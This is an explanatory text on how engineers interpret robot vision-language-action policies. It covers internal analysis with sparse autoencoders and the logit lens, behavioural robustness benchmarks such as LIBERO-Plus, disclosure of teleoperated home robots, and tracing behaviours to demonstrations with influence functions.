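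Suppose an engineer looks only at neuron 1 and shows the robot one thing at a time. The neuron is positive for the person and negative for the cup and the tray, so she labels it a person detector. Later, a person and a cup are both fully present, and the cup pulls the neuron's value down to 0.5. Seeing only that value, she wrongly concludes that the network has only weakly detected a person. If she switches neuron 1 off to remove the response to people, she also weakens the network's response to a cup shown alone, from 1 to 0.75.

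An engineer who knew all three directions could avoid these mistakes by reading both neurons together. In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance, or even how many there are. Each layer of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, passes on 4,096 numbers at every position in its input. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), superposition makes individual neurons poor units of interpretation. One response is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, but warn against assuming that a robot policy's features will separate cleanly.

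### ALVINN at the bridge

The problem is older than today's large networks. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a Humvee to drive itself. According to Scientific American, he would drive for a few minutes while a neural network learned from the camera images and his steering, and then let the network take over. One day the Humvee swerved to one side as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel.

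Pomerleau's system was called ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he reports that it could learn to drive a modified Chevy van in under five minutes by watching a person's reactions. Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, list 960 inputs, from a 30-by-32 image, and 3,994 weights. A vision-language-action model with three billion weights has about 750,000 times as many.

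Back in the lab, Pomerleau tested the network's responses to many images and found the cause. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road went, and the bridge's appearance disrupted this. Nobody had programmed it to use the grass. On the roads where Pomerleau trained it, the edge of the grass presumably ran parallel to the road, so steering by the grass gave the right answer and training did not correct it.

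In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reports a related redundancy in the sensors. The video image alone was enough for accurate driving on a single-lane road, and the laser rangefinder alone was enough for avoiding obstacles. When two sources each suffice, you can't tell from a low training error which one the network uses. He also found that five hidden neurons, those between the input and the output, were enough to drive accurately in a variety of situations, which he attributed to the distributed representation.

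ALVINN is evidence that size alone doesn't explain the black box problem. Its weights would fit on a few sheets of paper, yet Pomerleau found its dependence on grass by experimenting with images. *Embodied Interpretability* proposes a more systematic version of his approach for VLAs, masking parts of the camera image to estimate how much each influences the predicted action.

### From random noise to a block of movements

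People can read a language model's output, but many VLAs output only numbers for the robot's movements, which they produce indirectly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes the method for two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Both use flow matching, a form of *denoising*, in which the network turns random numbers into a chunk of movements step by step.

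During training, the program takes a chunk of recorded actions, x_1, and a chunk of random noise of the same size, x_0. It mixes them in a proportion t, which it chooses at random between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1

The network receives the mixture, the value of t, and the information from the camera and the instruction. It learns to predict x_1 − x_0, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. For example, if the recorded speed is 0.30 and the noise is 0.90, the mixture halfway between them is 0.60 and the correct prediction is 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60.

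When the robot is working, it has no recorded action to aim for. The program starts from fresh noise, uses the network to predict a direction, moves the numbers slightly in that direction and repeats. With ten steps and perfect predictions, 0.90 would become 0.84, then 0.78, and finally 0.30. In π0.5, the program does this for 50 consecutive movements at once.

This makes it hard to say when the network "decided" to slow down. Every denoising step runs the action expert again and produces a new set of activations covering all 50 movements. An engineer who examines one step may find no sign of the slowdown because it arises in another.

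Some VLAs avoid this complication. OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of OpenVLA, computes eight movements in one pass, according to the project page of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*.

Denoising is also one source of the randomness that people confuse with opacity. π0.5 starts from random noise, so it can produce different movements from the same image and instruction unless an engineer reuses the same noise. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't start from noise, but its seven billion weights are just as opaque.

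The randomness does matter for finding causes. To reproduce a decision, an engineer has to log the starting noise too. When she compares two instructions, she should use the same noise for both or run each one many times. Otherwise she may mistake a difference caused by the noise for an effect of the instructions.

### Each movement changes the next image

A robot works in a *closed loop*, where each movement changes what the camera shows next, and the new image influences the following movement. Small errors can therefore grow or shrink. If the arm starts 1 millimetre off and each step makes the error 2% larger, it will be about 7 millimetres off after 100 steps. If each step instead makes the error 2% smaller, it will be only about 0.13 millimetres off. We can't tell which will happen from the size of the first error.

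Jin and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of OpenVLA with a close copy from a sparse autoencoder, then let the simulated robot carry on. At layer 16, the copy captured 99.9% of the variation in the original activations, but using it reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68% of rollouts to zero.

They attribute the failures to both the form of the output and the closed loop. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, the units a language model produces, and each token selects one of 256 ranges of values, called bins. A small error in the activations can push a token into the wrong bin, and the mistakes accumulate from step to step. The failed robots typically slowed almost to a standstill and stayed there. Because the arm wasn't moving, the camera image didn't change, so the network received no new input that might have got it moving again.

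π0.5 was much more robust. At one layer of its vision-language part, the copy captured only 96.3% of the variation, yet the robot still succeeded in 97.8% of rollouts. The less accurate copy thus preserved the behaviour, and the more accurate one destroyed it. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to π0.5's continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better than OpenVLA's bins.

To test a claim about what happens inside a robot's network, researchers therefore have to run the robot, which takes a lot of time. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation. At one minute per rollout, that many would take a single real robot about 290 days of continuous running. They reported results from 26 or 50 rollouts per test on their physical arm. The results can also be hard to interpret, because a changed movement may be noise, and counting successes misses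 changes that don't affect whether the robot finishes the task.

### What language-model tools take for granted

Researchers developed most current methods for looking inside neural networks on language models. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* argues that these methods depend on seven convenient properties of language models, and it gives a numbered caution for each (A1 to A7). It sorts vision-language-action models (VLAs) into seven types and finds that each type lacks between two and six of the properties. Its abstract lists five of the properties, and the designs of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 illustrate how VLAs can lack them.

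| Property of a language model | What it makes possible | How a VLA can differ |
|---|---|---|
| One residual stream, a running set of activations that every layer reads and adds to | Following information along a single path | π0.5 has one stream in its vision-language part and another in its action expert |
| One unembedding matrix, a table of weights that converts the final activations into scores for words | Translating activations into words | An action expert produces movements |
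| Layers that are all alike | Comparing layers fairly | GR00T N1.7 alternates between two kinds of layer, and only some of them take in the instruction |
| One pass through the network per output | Linking an output to one set of activations | Denoising takes several passes |
| A target token that researchers can check | Measuring whether a change made the right word more likely | Many different movements can complete the same task |

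The unembedding matrix is the basis of a popular tool called the *logit lens*. Researchers apply the matrix to the activations from a middle layer of a language model to see which words the model ranks highest at that point. If the model is completing "the cup is on the", "table" might move up to first place in the ranking over successive layers.

The calculation works on any list of numbers of the right length, so it always produces a top-scoring word. If a researcher applies it to activations that the network uses for movement and gets "slow", the word may be a coincidence. *Mechanist* (2026) notes in its survey of methods that the reliability of such translations depends on how well the activations line up with the model's output space. Jin and colleagues conclude that the logit lens does not transfer to VLAs.

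That may be too strong for the parts of a VLA that come from a language model. Häon and colleagues translated activations in OpenVLA and π0, an earlier model in the π0.5 series, into words and found directions related to speed and movement. Strengthening these directions changed the robot's behaviour, both in simulation and on a real arm. These changes were their evidence that the words meant something, since the translation would have produced words even if they meant nothing.

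If a language model should answer "Paris", researchers can measure how a change inside the network affects the score for "Paris". A robot's action has no such target token, and when a robot reaches around a cup, the left and the right side may both be fine. Wulff and Cangelosi used the recorded demonstration as the target and measured how altered instructions affected the prediction error. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had an especially strong effect. They acknowledge that this method shows whether and where the wording influences the action, but not whether the model interprets the wording correctly.

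The exact way to measure a layer's influence is to replace its activations and run the network again, which takes one extra run per replacement. A common shortcut, *attribution patching*, estimates the effect for all layers at once from how fast the error changes when the activations change very slightly. This works if the error keeps changing at the same rate. If the error is flat at first and then rises steeply, the shortcut gives an effect near zero for a layer that matters a great deal. In tests, the estimates closely followed the exact results in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. The shortcut produces a ranking of layers for both models, so a researcher who used only the shortcut could not tell that the π0.5 ranking was unreliable.

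A VLA can have these problems even if it is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The action experts of both models are transformers. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, attributes part of the difficulty to the frequent combination of transformers with denoising. Outside robotics, *Diffusion-CAM* (2026) similarly notes that explanation methods based on word-by-word generation are unsuitable for models that generate text by denoising.

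Averaging activations is a harmless habit in work on language models, but it can cause problems in robots. To simplify their analysis, Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 positions in a chunk of movements. A sparse autoencoder then reproduced the averages with an R² above 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect copy. But when they put the reproduced averages back into the network, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

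The score correctly measured how closely the copy matched the average, but not whether averaging had removed useful information. If a gripper closes in the first half of a chunk (−1) and opens in the second (+1), the average is 0, and even a perfect copy of that 0 contains no information about when to close the gripper. In π0.5, averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. In SmolVLA, averaging made little difference, so a researcher who tested the method only there would have had no reason to expect the failure.

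## What watching and testing a robot from outside can show

Because a network's activations are hard to interpret, people often judge a robot only by what it does. They can watch it work, or change something in front of it and compare its responses. Neither requires access to the code or weights.

### Guessing who is in control

Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, tested whether people can tell a program from a person when both act through the same robot. Two participants sat in separate rooms, each sharing an on-screen task with an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, beside them. According to Wells, in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects*, the person pressed a button for one colour or shape and the robot pressed for the other. Either a program or the participant in the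 other room chose when the robot pressed. After 100 trials, the participants had to say which had controlled the robot's presses.

The team had measured people's speed and accuracy and programmed the robot to vary slightly around the average, according to the Italian Institute of Technology's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*. The robot's reaction times therefore fell within the human range, but they weren't distributed like human ones, which usually bunch together at the fast end, with a long tail of slow responses.

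When the program was in control, participants were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When a person was in control, they were right more often. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that the programmed robot had passed a non-verbal version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. But people who were only guessing would have answered "a person" equally often in both conditions. The actual participants gave that answer more often when a person was in control, so as a group they did pick up something from the timing.

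Irregular timing is poor evidence that a person is controlling a robot or that the robot learned its behaviour, because a programmer can add it with one line of code that draws a random delay. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes earlier experiments in which a robot pointed or looked at a screen, either after a fixed delay or with human timing. In the looking version, the human timing came from recorded key presses, so the "human-controlled" robot was playing back stored numbers.

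People may also assume that a robot is acting alone. In *Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interaction with Reachy Mini*, Dinh, Lin and colleagues had 17 people interact with a small desktop robot for a minute and guess whether a person was operating it. Some saw both versions, which gave 21 judgements.

| Who controlled the robot | Judged autonomous | Judged remote-controlled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 6 | 4 | 60% |
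| A person | 9 | 2 | 18% |

Overall, 8 of the 21 judgements were correct, but the sample is too small to distinguish this result from guessing. Dinh and colleagues take it as a sign that their software behaved convincingly. The table suggests a simpler explanation, that most participants answered "autonomous" whatever they saw. The software also mixed learned and programmed behaviour, which participants did not have to identify. A trained model picked responses from a library of 81 pre-recorded expressions, and written rules decided which response had priority.

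### What makers disclose about home robots

If people tend to assume that robots act autonomously, a video of one doing housework can mislead them without containing a false statement. The best-documented case is Neo, a home robot that 1X put up for pre-order in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Neo did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter, because a person in a virtual reality headset was steering it. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, Neo took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it almost fell while closing a dishwasher. A viewer who didn't know about the operator might have wrongly blamed an immature network for this slowness.

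1X was open about the arrangement. On its website, as quoted by The NESS (2025), it says that Neo "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" for chores it doesn't know. The rings at Neo's ears change colour while an expert is connected, SMARTmania reports. If the light works as described, it is better evidence of who is in control than the robot's movements are. Tesla was less open in October 2024. People remotely controlled some of what its Optimus robots did while serving drinks at an event, and Elon Musk did not mention this on stage.

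How much Neo can do alone is less clear. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* said that it could do only very basic things, such as opening a door, and that anything longer than 30 seconds was probably too much. In January 2026, 1X announced a model that generates a video of what the robot should do and translates it into movements (1X, 2026). One of the company's researchers said that the model could turn any prompt into a "fully autonomous robot action", even with unfamiliar tasks and objects. The press release lists ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door among the examples, but gives no success rates or number of attempts. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has been more cautious, saying that Neo would handle most tasks autonomously later in 2026 but that the quality would not be great at first, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

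When an expert operates Neo remotely, the session also provides training data, so a task that a person performs through the robot this month may become a learned behaviour after the next update and look much the same. A truthful claim of autonomy rules out a remote operator, but the robot may still be following a programmed routine or repeating a memorised demonstration.

An observer could cut the robot's connections, which for Neo are Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. If it keeps folding laundry competently, nobody is steering it over those links. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because many robots run part of their software on remote computers. According to SlashGear, a Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December, apparently because its operator had disconnected. The collapse alone would not show whether the robot had lost its operator or its connection to a server.

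### Dances and backflips

A dancing robot may have nobody at the controls and still follow a sequence in which people chose every step. Engineers often produce these dances by motion tracking. They record a dancer or animate the moves, adapt the poses to the robot's proportions, and train a network in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the robot's pose is to the target pose.

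Peng, Abbeel and colleagues used this method in *DeepMimic* (2018) to teach simulated characters backflips and cartwheels. One part of their reward compared the joint angles:

pose reward = exp(−2 × sum of squared differences)

A perfect match scores 1, and a sum of 0.5 scores about 0.37. The network also received a number between 0 and 1 indicating how much of the recorded clip had elapsed.

The recording specifies where the limbs should be, but not the motor commands that keep a robot upright on a particular floor. If somebody nudges the robot and it takes a small extra step, that step comes from training, not the recording. The robot can then rejoin the dance at the point the music has reached. So the audience is watching a robot use learned balancing to perform a sequence that people fixed.

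The sequence itself can be programmed or learned. If engineers load the dance as a file for the network to follow, the sequence is programmed, and they can swap in another dance without retraining. If they trained the network on that one dance, the robot has memorised the sequence in its weights. The two look alike on stage. In either case, a backflip is good evidence that the robot can balance but very little evidence that it would notice a chair in its way.

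### Changing one thing at a time

Moving the chair would be more informative than watching another backflip. The general method is to change one thing, predict what a fixed routine and an adaptive policy would each do, and compare the robot's behaviour with both predictions. For the arm that carries a cup to a tray, the predictions might be as follows.

| Change | A fixed routine | A policy that adapts |
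|---|---|---|
| Move the cup 10 cm | Closes the gripper at the old position | Closes it at the new position |
| Remove the cup | Closes the gripper on air | Waits or searches |
| Ask for the bowl beside the cup | Fetches the cup | Fetches the bowl |
| Repaint the wall | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
| Start the arm 10 cm to the left | Reaches the cup if it replays positions, misses by 10 cm if it replays movements | Reaches the cup |

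Repainting the wall can't distinguish a learned policy from a programmed routine, since neither should react, but it can expose a policy that uses the wall to guide its movements, as Pomerleau's driving network used the grass to steer. Changing the arm's starting position can also mislead, because a routine stored as a list of positions will pass the test without sensing anything in the scene. Its next command sends the arm to the right place from anywhere.

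Measuring where the arm goes shows more than recording only whether it succeeds. Suppose an engineer moves the cup 10 cm and the gripper's closing point also moves 10 cm. The ratio of the second distance to the first is 1, and the arm is following the cup. A ratio of 0 means the arm is going to the old place. At 0.4, the policy is responding to the cup's position but the arm still misses, so the success rate would be the same as at 0. The engineer also needs repeated runs with nothing changed, to measure how much the closing point varies by itself.

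### From above 90% to near zero

LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark, originally had very little of this kind of variation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. They made larger changes to the objects' appearance and position, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings, and tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Models that had succeeded in more than 90% of standard rollouts dropped to success rates as low as 0.0%.

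The collapse came mainly when the team moved objects or altered the task, while the effects of new colours, wordings and backgrounds varied between models. With displaced objects in one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, but OpenVLA and π0 never did. In a test that moved objects progressively further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units, and that of π0.5 did so at roughly 0.4.

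A success rate that falls to zero doesn't prove that a policy is replaying a memorised movement, since an unfamiliar scene could also make it freeze or wander. The way the models failed is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues saw the arm head for where the object had been in training. When they took the salad dressing away, the gripper closed on air. When they put alphabet soup in its place, the arm grasped the soup, and when they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when given one instruction to do both.

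*LIBERO-Plus* is broader, covering ten models and seven kinds of change. The success rates of four of the models, in percent, show how much performance depends on the kind of change.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
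| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Before the changes, these four models scored within three points of one another. With a different camera viewpoint, the best scored 55 points higher than the worst. The layout row combines two changes that had very different effects. Adding distracting objects barely affected several models, including π0 and UniVLA, whereas moving the target object lowered their scores sharply.

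A policy can score well on such a test because it ignores its input. OpenVLA-OFT appeared to cope well with reworded instructions, so *LIBERO-Plus* also tested it with no instruction at all. On one group of tasks its success rate hardly changed, which suggests it had been ignoring the instructions there rather than understanding them. To tell a robust policy from one that ignores its input, a tester needs some changes that should alter the behaviour and others that should not.

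When the team replaced the images from every camera with black frames, success fell almost to zero. A recording played back on a timer needs no camera, so it would have kept working on the unchanged tasks. These policies may have memorised where things are, but they evidently also use what they see. The test can't measure how much they use the images, because a black frame is itself an unfamiliar input. With only the outside camera black, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts, relying on the wrist camera. This also helps explain why the lighting changes did them so little harm.

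### Newer models

By late 2026 the best results on *LIBERO-Plus* were much higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, a relative of VLAs that also learns to predict how a scene will change. The model succeeded in 87.8% of the altered tasks, compared with 98.2% of the original ones. With altered starting poses, it succeeded in 96.2% of tasks, compared with 6.6% for π0. Learned policies therefore need not be as brittle as the 2025 models were, although changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remained difficult.

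The strongest competitor in that comparison, π0.5, scored 85.7%. Zhou and colleagues found that this model succeeded 38% of the time when objects were displaced. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests and possibly from differently trained copies of the model. A high score also covers only the changes tested. None of the seven changes in *LIBERO-Plus* makes an object heavier, so the test wouldn't have revealed the insensitivity to weight that Xu found.

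Another recent benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), compares each policy's performance on changed tasks with its own performance on unchanged ones, using the same test software. If one policy's success rate drops from 98% to 49% and another's from 60% to 49%, their final scores are equal, but the first policy has lost half its successes and the second has lost less than a fifth.

### Hiding parts of the camera image

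A benchmark can establish that a new background upsets a policy without identifying which part of the background matters. *Embodied Interpretability*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, describes a way to find out. The program takes a recorded camera image and computes the policy's action. It then blurs a random selection of patches, computes the action again, and repeats this with many different selections. A patch gets a high score if the action tends to change a lot when the program blurs it:

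score of a patch = (sum of the squared changes in action over all selections that blur it) ÷ (number of times we expect the program to blur it)

The paper calls this the Interventional Significance Score, or ISS. Suppose the program uses 100 selections, each blurring half of the image. If the squared change averages 0.04 when the cup is blurred and 0.01 when it isn't, the cup scores 0.04. A patch of wall that the policy ignores will still score about 0.025, because half of the selections that blur the wall also blur the cup. So the scores are useful for ranking patches, but a score above zero doesn't mean a patch matters.

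The other measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR), is the share of the highest-ranked patches that lie on things irrelevant to the task, such as the wall, reflections and distracting objects. At a cut-off of 10%, the program takes the patches that account for the top 10% of the total score. If 12 of 40 such patches lie on the wall, the ratio is 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, 23 of which it had not seen in training. Tasks with a higher ratio tended to have a lower success rate, with a correlation of −0.77 at the cut-off that gave the strongest result of the five tried. The calculation pooled familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so part of the correlation may reflect that the policy did better, and looked in more sensible places, on tasks it had practised. The correlation would be more convincing if it also held among the unfamiliar tasks alone.

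The method is practical for investigating a decision afterwards. With 100 selections, it took 5.18 seconds per moment, compared with 0.079 seconds for the policy's normal calculation. Blurring each patch separately would need 768 calculations for three cameras with 256 patches each. But the program works on recorded images, so it measures only the immediate change in the action, not how that change would grow as the robot moved.

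The method also works poorly when several actions are equally good, because blurring a shadow might then greatly change the arm's route without affecting the task. With π0.5, part of the change may also come from the random starting noise. Someone also has to mark which parts of the image are irrelevant. A simulator provides these labels exactly, but for real images the team would normally depend on another trained network, whose mistakes would affect the ratio.

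### What outside tests cannot settle

Better experiments will not remove every ambiguity. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, considered machines with a finite number of internal states, which an experimenter can study only by applying inputs and recording outputs. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have produced the same record, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

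If an engineer tests the cup-carrying arm in 1,000 rollouts, another arm containing a counter could behave identically in all of them and then stop slowing near people on the next one. Ashby's limit is different because it involves two relay circuits that behave identically for every input, so no experiment of any length can tell them apart.

Moore also found that experiments can identify certain machines if the experimenter knows the maximum number of internal states in advance. This is little help with a robot, because one megabyte of memory alone can be in 2 to the power of 8 million states.

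In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length, and the machine finds one that begins like the current exchange and types the next line. It could pass as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

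A similar table can reproduce any finite record of a robot's behaviour. If the 1,000 rollouts lasted 300 steps each, the table would need at most 300,000 entries, each pairing what the robot had sensed up to that point with its next movement. It would reproduce both the robot's mistakes and its adjustments when a cup was moved.

But someone who has to prepare the table before the test doesn't know which entries it will need. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits, so no table could cover them all. If the engineer chooses 100 new cup positions after the developers have frozen the policy, and the arm reaches the cup each time, she can reasonably conclude that it isn't replaying a stored list of movements. Moore's and Block's arguments rule out proof from a finite test, but the test can still give good evidence that the policy adapts within the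 range she tried.

Outside tests show much less about whether a behaviour was learned or programmed, because either kind of policy could have produced any given result. The arm that found all 100 cups may use a trained network, or hand-written code that locates the cup and calculates a path. An arm that keeps returning to an empty spot may have memorised a demonstration, or a programmer may have typed in the coordinates.

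Some results still make one origin more likely. Suppose the cup-carrying arm slows only for people in blue work jackets. It would be odd for a programmer to write that rule, but a network could easily learn it if everybody in the demonstrations wore a blue jacket. Say the engineer thinks such behaviour would occur in 1 of 100 programmed arms and 1 of 5 learned ones. If she first thought both origins equally likely, the odds are now 20 to 1 that the slowing is learned, a probability of about 95%. However, both of her starting figures are guesses, and she can't improve them much without looking at the code or the demonstrations.

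## Tracing a behaviour back to its training data

If the engineer has the demonstrations, she can test where a behaviour came from more directly than by watching the robot. She removes the data she suspects, retrains the policy with the same code, and checks whether the behaviour is still there.

### Removing data and retraining

Suppose the cup-carrying arm learned from 200 demonstrations, and in 20 of them the operators slowed down near a person. The engineer trains five networks on all 200 demonstrations, each from different random starting weights, and five more without those 20. If the arm slows to about 0.18 metres per second near a person with the first five networks but stays at about 0.30 with the others, it learned to slow down from those 20 demonstrations. She should also train some networks with 20 randomly chosen demonstrations removed instead, since losing a tenth of the data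 may change a policy whatever that data contained.

If the arm slows down in every case, the cause may be a written rule or data that she left in, such as the much larger collection on which somebody else pretrained the network.

The test takes many more training runs when she doesn't know which demonstrations to suspect. Removing each of the 200 demonstrations in turn, and training five networks each time, takes 1,000 runs, and she may still find nothing. If 20 demonstrations teach the same habit, removing one leaves 19 that still teach it. She can't try every combination either, because the number of possible subsets has 61 digits.

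A policy depends more on individual demonstrations in some tasks than in others. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for a simulated lifting task, while in another task removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, save training runs by using random subsets. They train a policy on each subset, measure how well it does, and then fit a score τ for every example so that the scores add up to the result:

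predicted result of a subset = sum of τ(z) over all examples z in the subset

If policies trained with a demonstration succeed 60% of the time on average and policies trained without it succeed 50% of the time, the demonstration's score is about ten points. Each training run therefore provides information about every demonstration. Dass and colleagues scored demonstrations this way using small networks on 50 simulated tasks, then trained on the top-scoring 10% of the data. On one task, the resulting policy succeeded seven times as often as a policy trained on all the data. For a larger network, repeated training would have taken too much compute, so they estimated the scores from gradients instead. This still took several times as much compute as training a policy on all the data.

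They also found that the most helpful and the most harmful examples typically looked alike and often came from the same robot or the same dataset. An engineer who searches the demonstrations for images that resemble a failure may therefore pick out the wrong ones.

Demonstrations are easy to remove because they exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the robot generates its own data during training, and its early attempts affect the later ones. An engineer would therefore more naturally change the training environment and repeat the whole run than delete a single attempt.

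### Estimating the effect without retraining

An *influence function* estimates what would happen if an example had counted slightly more or less in training. Agia and colleagues give the formula as

Ψ(ẑ, z) = −∇f(ẑ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

- z is the training example, and ẑ is the situation that the engineer is asking about.
- ℓ(z) is the network's error on z. Its gradient, ∇ℓ(z), lists how fast this error rises as each weight increases.
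- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training error curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the distance that the weights move. They move far in directions where the error is nearly flat and very little where it is steep.
- f(ẑ) is the quantity to explain, such as the arm's speed with a person nearby, and ∇f(ẑ) lists how it responds to each weight. The raised T means that we multiply the matching entries and add them up.
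- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error.

With n training examples, removing z changes f by about −Ψ/n.

For example, a "network" might have a single weight, which is the speed it commands near people. Four operators demonstrated speeds of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, and the error on each demonstration is the squared difference from the weight. Training minimises the average error, so the trained weight is the mean, 0.25. For the slow demonstration, ∇ℓ is 2 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.30. H is 2, and ∇f is 1 because the speed is the weight itself. The influence is −0.30 ÷ 2 = −0.15, so removing the slow demonstration should raise the speed by 0.15 ÷ 4 = 0.0375.

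Retraining on the other three demonstrations gives 0.30, an actual rise of 0.05. The estimate is 25% too low because one demonstration in four is a large share of the data. If the slow demonstration were one of 100, the estimate would be only 1% too low.

The calculation is much harder for real networks. With three billion weights, H would have nine billion billion entries, so researchers compress the gradients and approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error, and it describes only a small shift from that minimum. A network retrained from scratch may settle somewhere else.

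### From one movement to a whole rollout

A robot's success depends on many movements in a row, so Agia and colleagues proceed in two stages. They first calculate how much each recorded moment in a demonstration made each movement in a rollout more or less likely, which they call the *action influence*. Then they add up these values and weight them by the outcome:

influence of a demonstration = average over rollouts of (R ÷ T) × sum of its action influences

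R is +1 for a successful rollout and −1 for a failed one, and T is the number of steps.

Action influences are more useful for finding out why an arm slows down, because they identify the demonstrations behind a movement whether or not the movement was a good one. Multiplying them by R produces a ranking that can be used to improve the dataset, which is the aim of most of this research.

Two of the team's experiments on a real arm still come close to the ideal test, because the team retrained on a different selection of data and checked how a specific behaviour changed. In one, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, by sliding it or picking it up and repositioning it first. Sliding demonstrations outnumbered the others two to one, and the trained policy always slid the bin. When the team shifted the weight inside the bin, a change the robot couldn't see, sliding failed every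 time. A policy retrained on data chosen with CUPID picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts.

In the other experiment, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, each movement occurred more often with a particular background colour. In front of a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. CUPID traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of a white background. After the team filtered the data, the arm succeeded in 21 of 25 rollouts, up from 11 of 25. A competing method, which compares images from successful and failed rollouts, wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book.

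Pomerleau had to try out images to discover that his driving network relied on grass, whereas CUPID traced the failures directly to the recordings responsible. However, the CUPID team had designed the bias into the data, so they knew what a correct answer looked like, which nobody knows with an ordinary dataset.

### Larger models

Several papers from 2026 adapt influence functions to VLAs or refine what they measure. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, report that averaging the influence over many test moments gives unstable scores, because most of the moments have nothing to do with the example. A recording of picking something up says little about how to turn a screw. They leave out H altogether and score each training moment by its best match among the test moments:

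score = highest value of g(test moment) · g(training moment)

Here g is the gradient scaled to length 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1. Training on the trajectories with the highest average scores beat training on trajectories selected by similarity by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots.

For the VLA GR00T N1, Lee and colleagues computed gradients only for the layers that produce the movements. This saves a lot of computation, but the scores leave out any effect a demonstration had on the vision layers. If the arm slows because it mistakes a coat stand for a person, the data responsible might not get high scores.

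CUPID's original policies had about 24 million weights. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to π0, which has more than a billion. For 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks, its approximations cut the computation from about 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). After training on half of the demonstrations, selected by score, π0 succeeded in 43.36% of standard rollouts, compared with 43.42% after training on all of them. On a real robot, training on two thirds of the data, also selected by score, raised the average success rate from 60% to 68%, while training on a random two thirds lowered it to 50%.

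The method covers only fine-tuning, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If the arm's caution came from pretraining, the calculation would still score every fine-tuning demonstration and rank one of them first. A high rank therefore isn't enough to show that a demonstration caused the behaviour.

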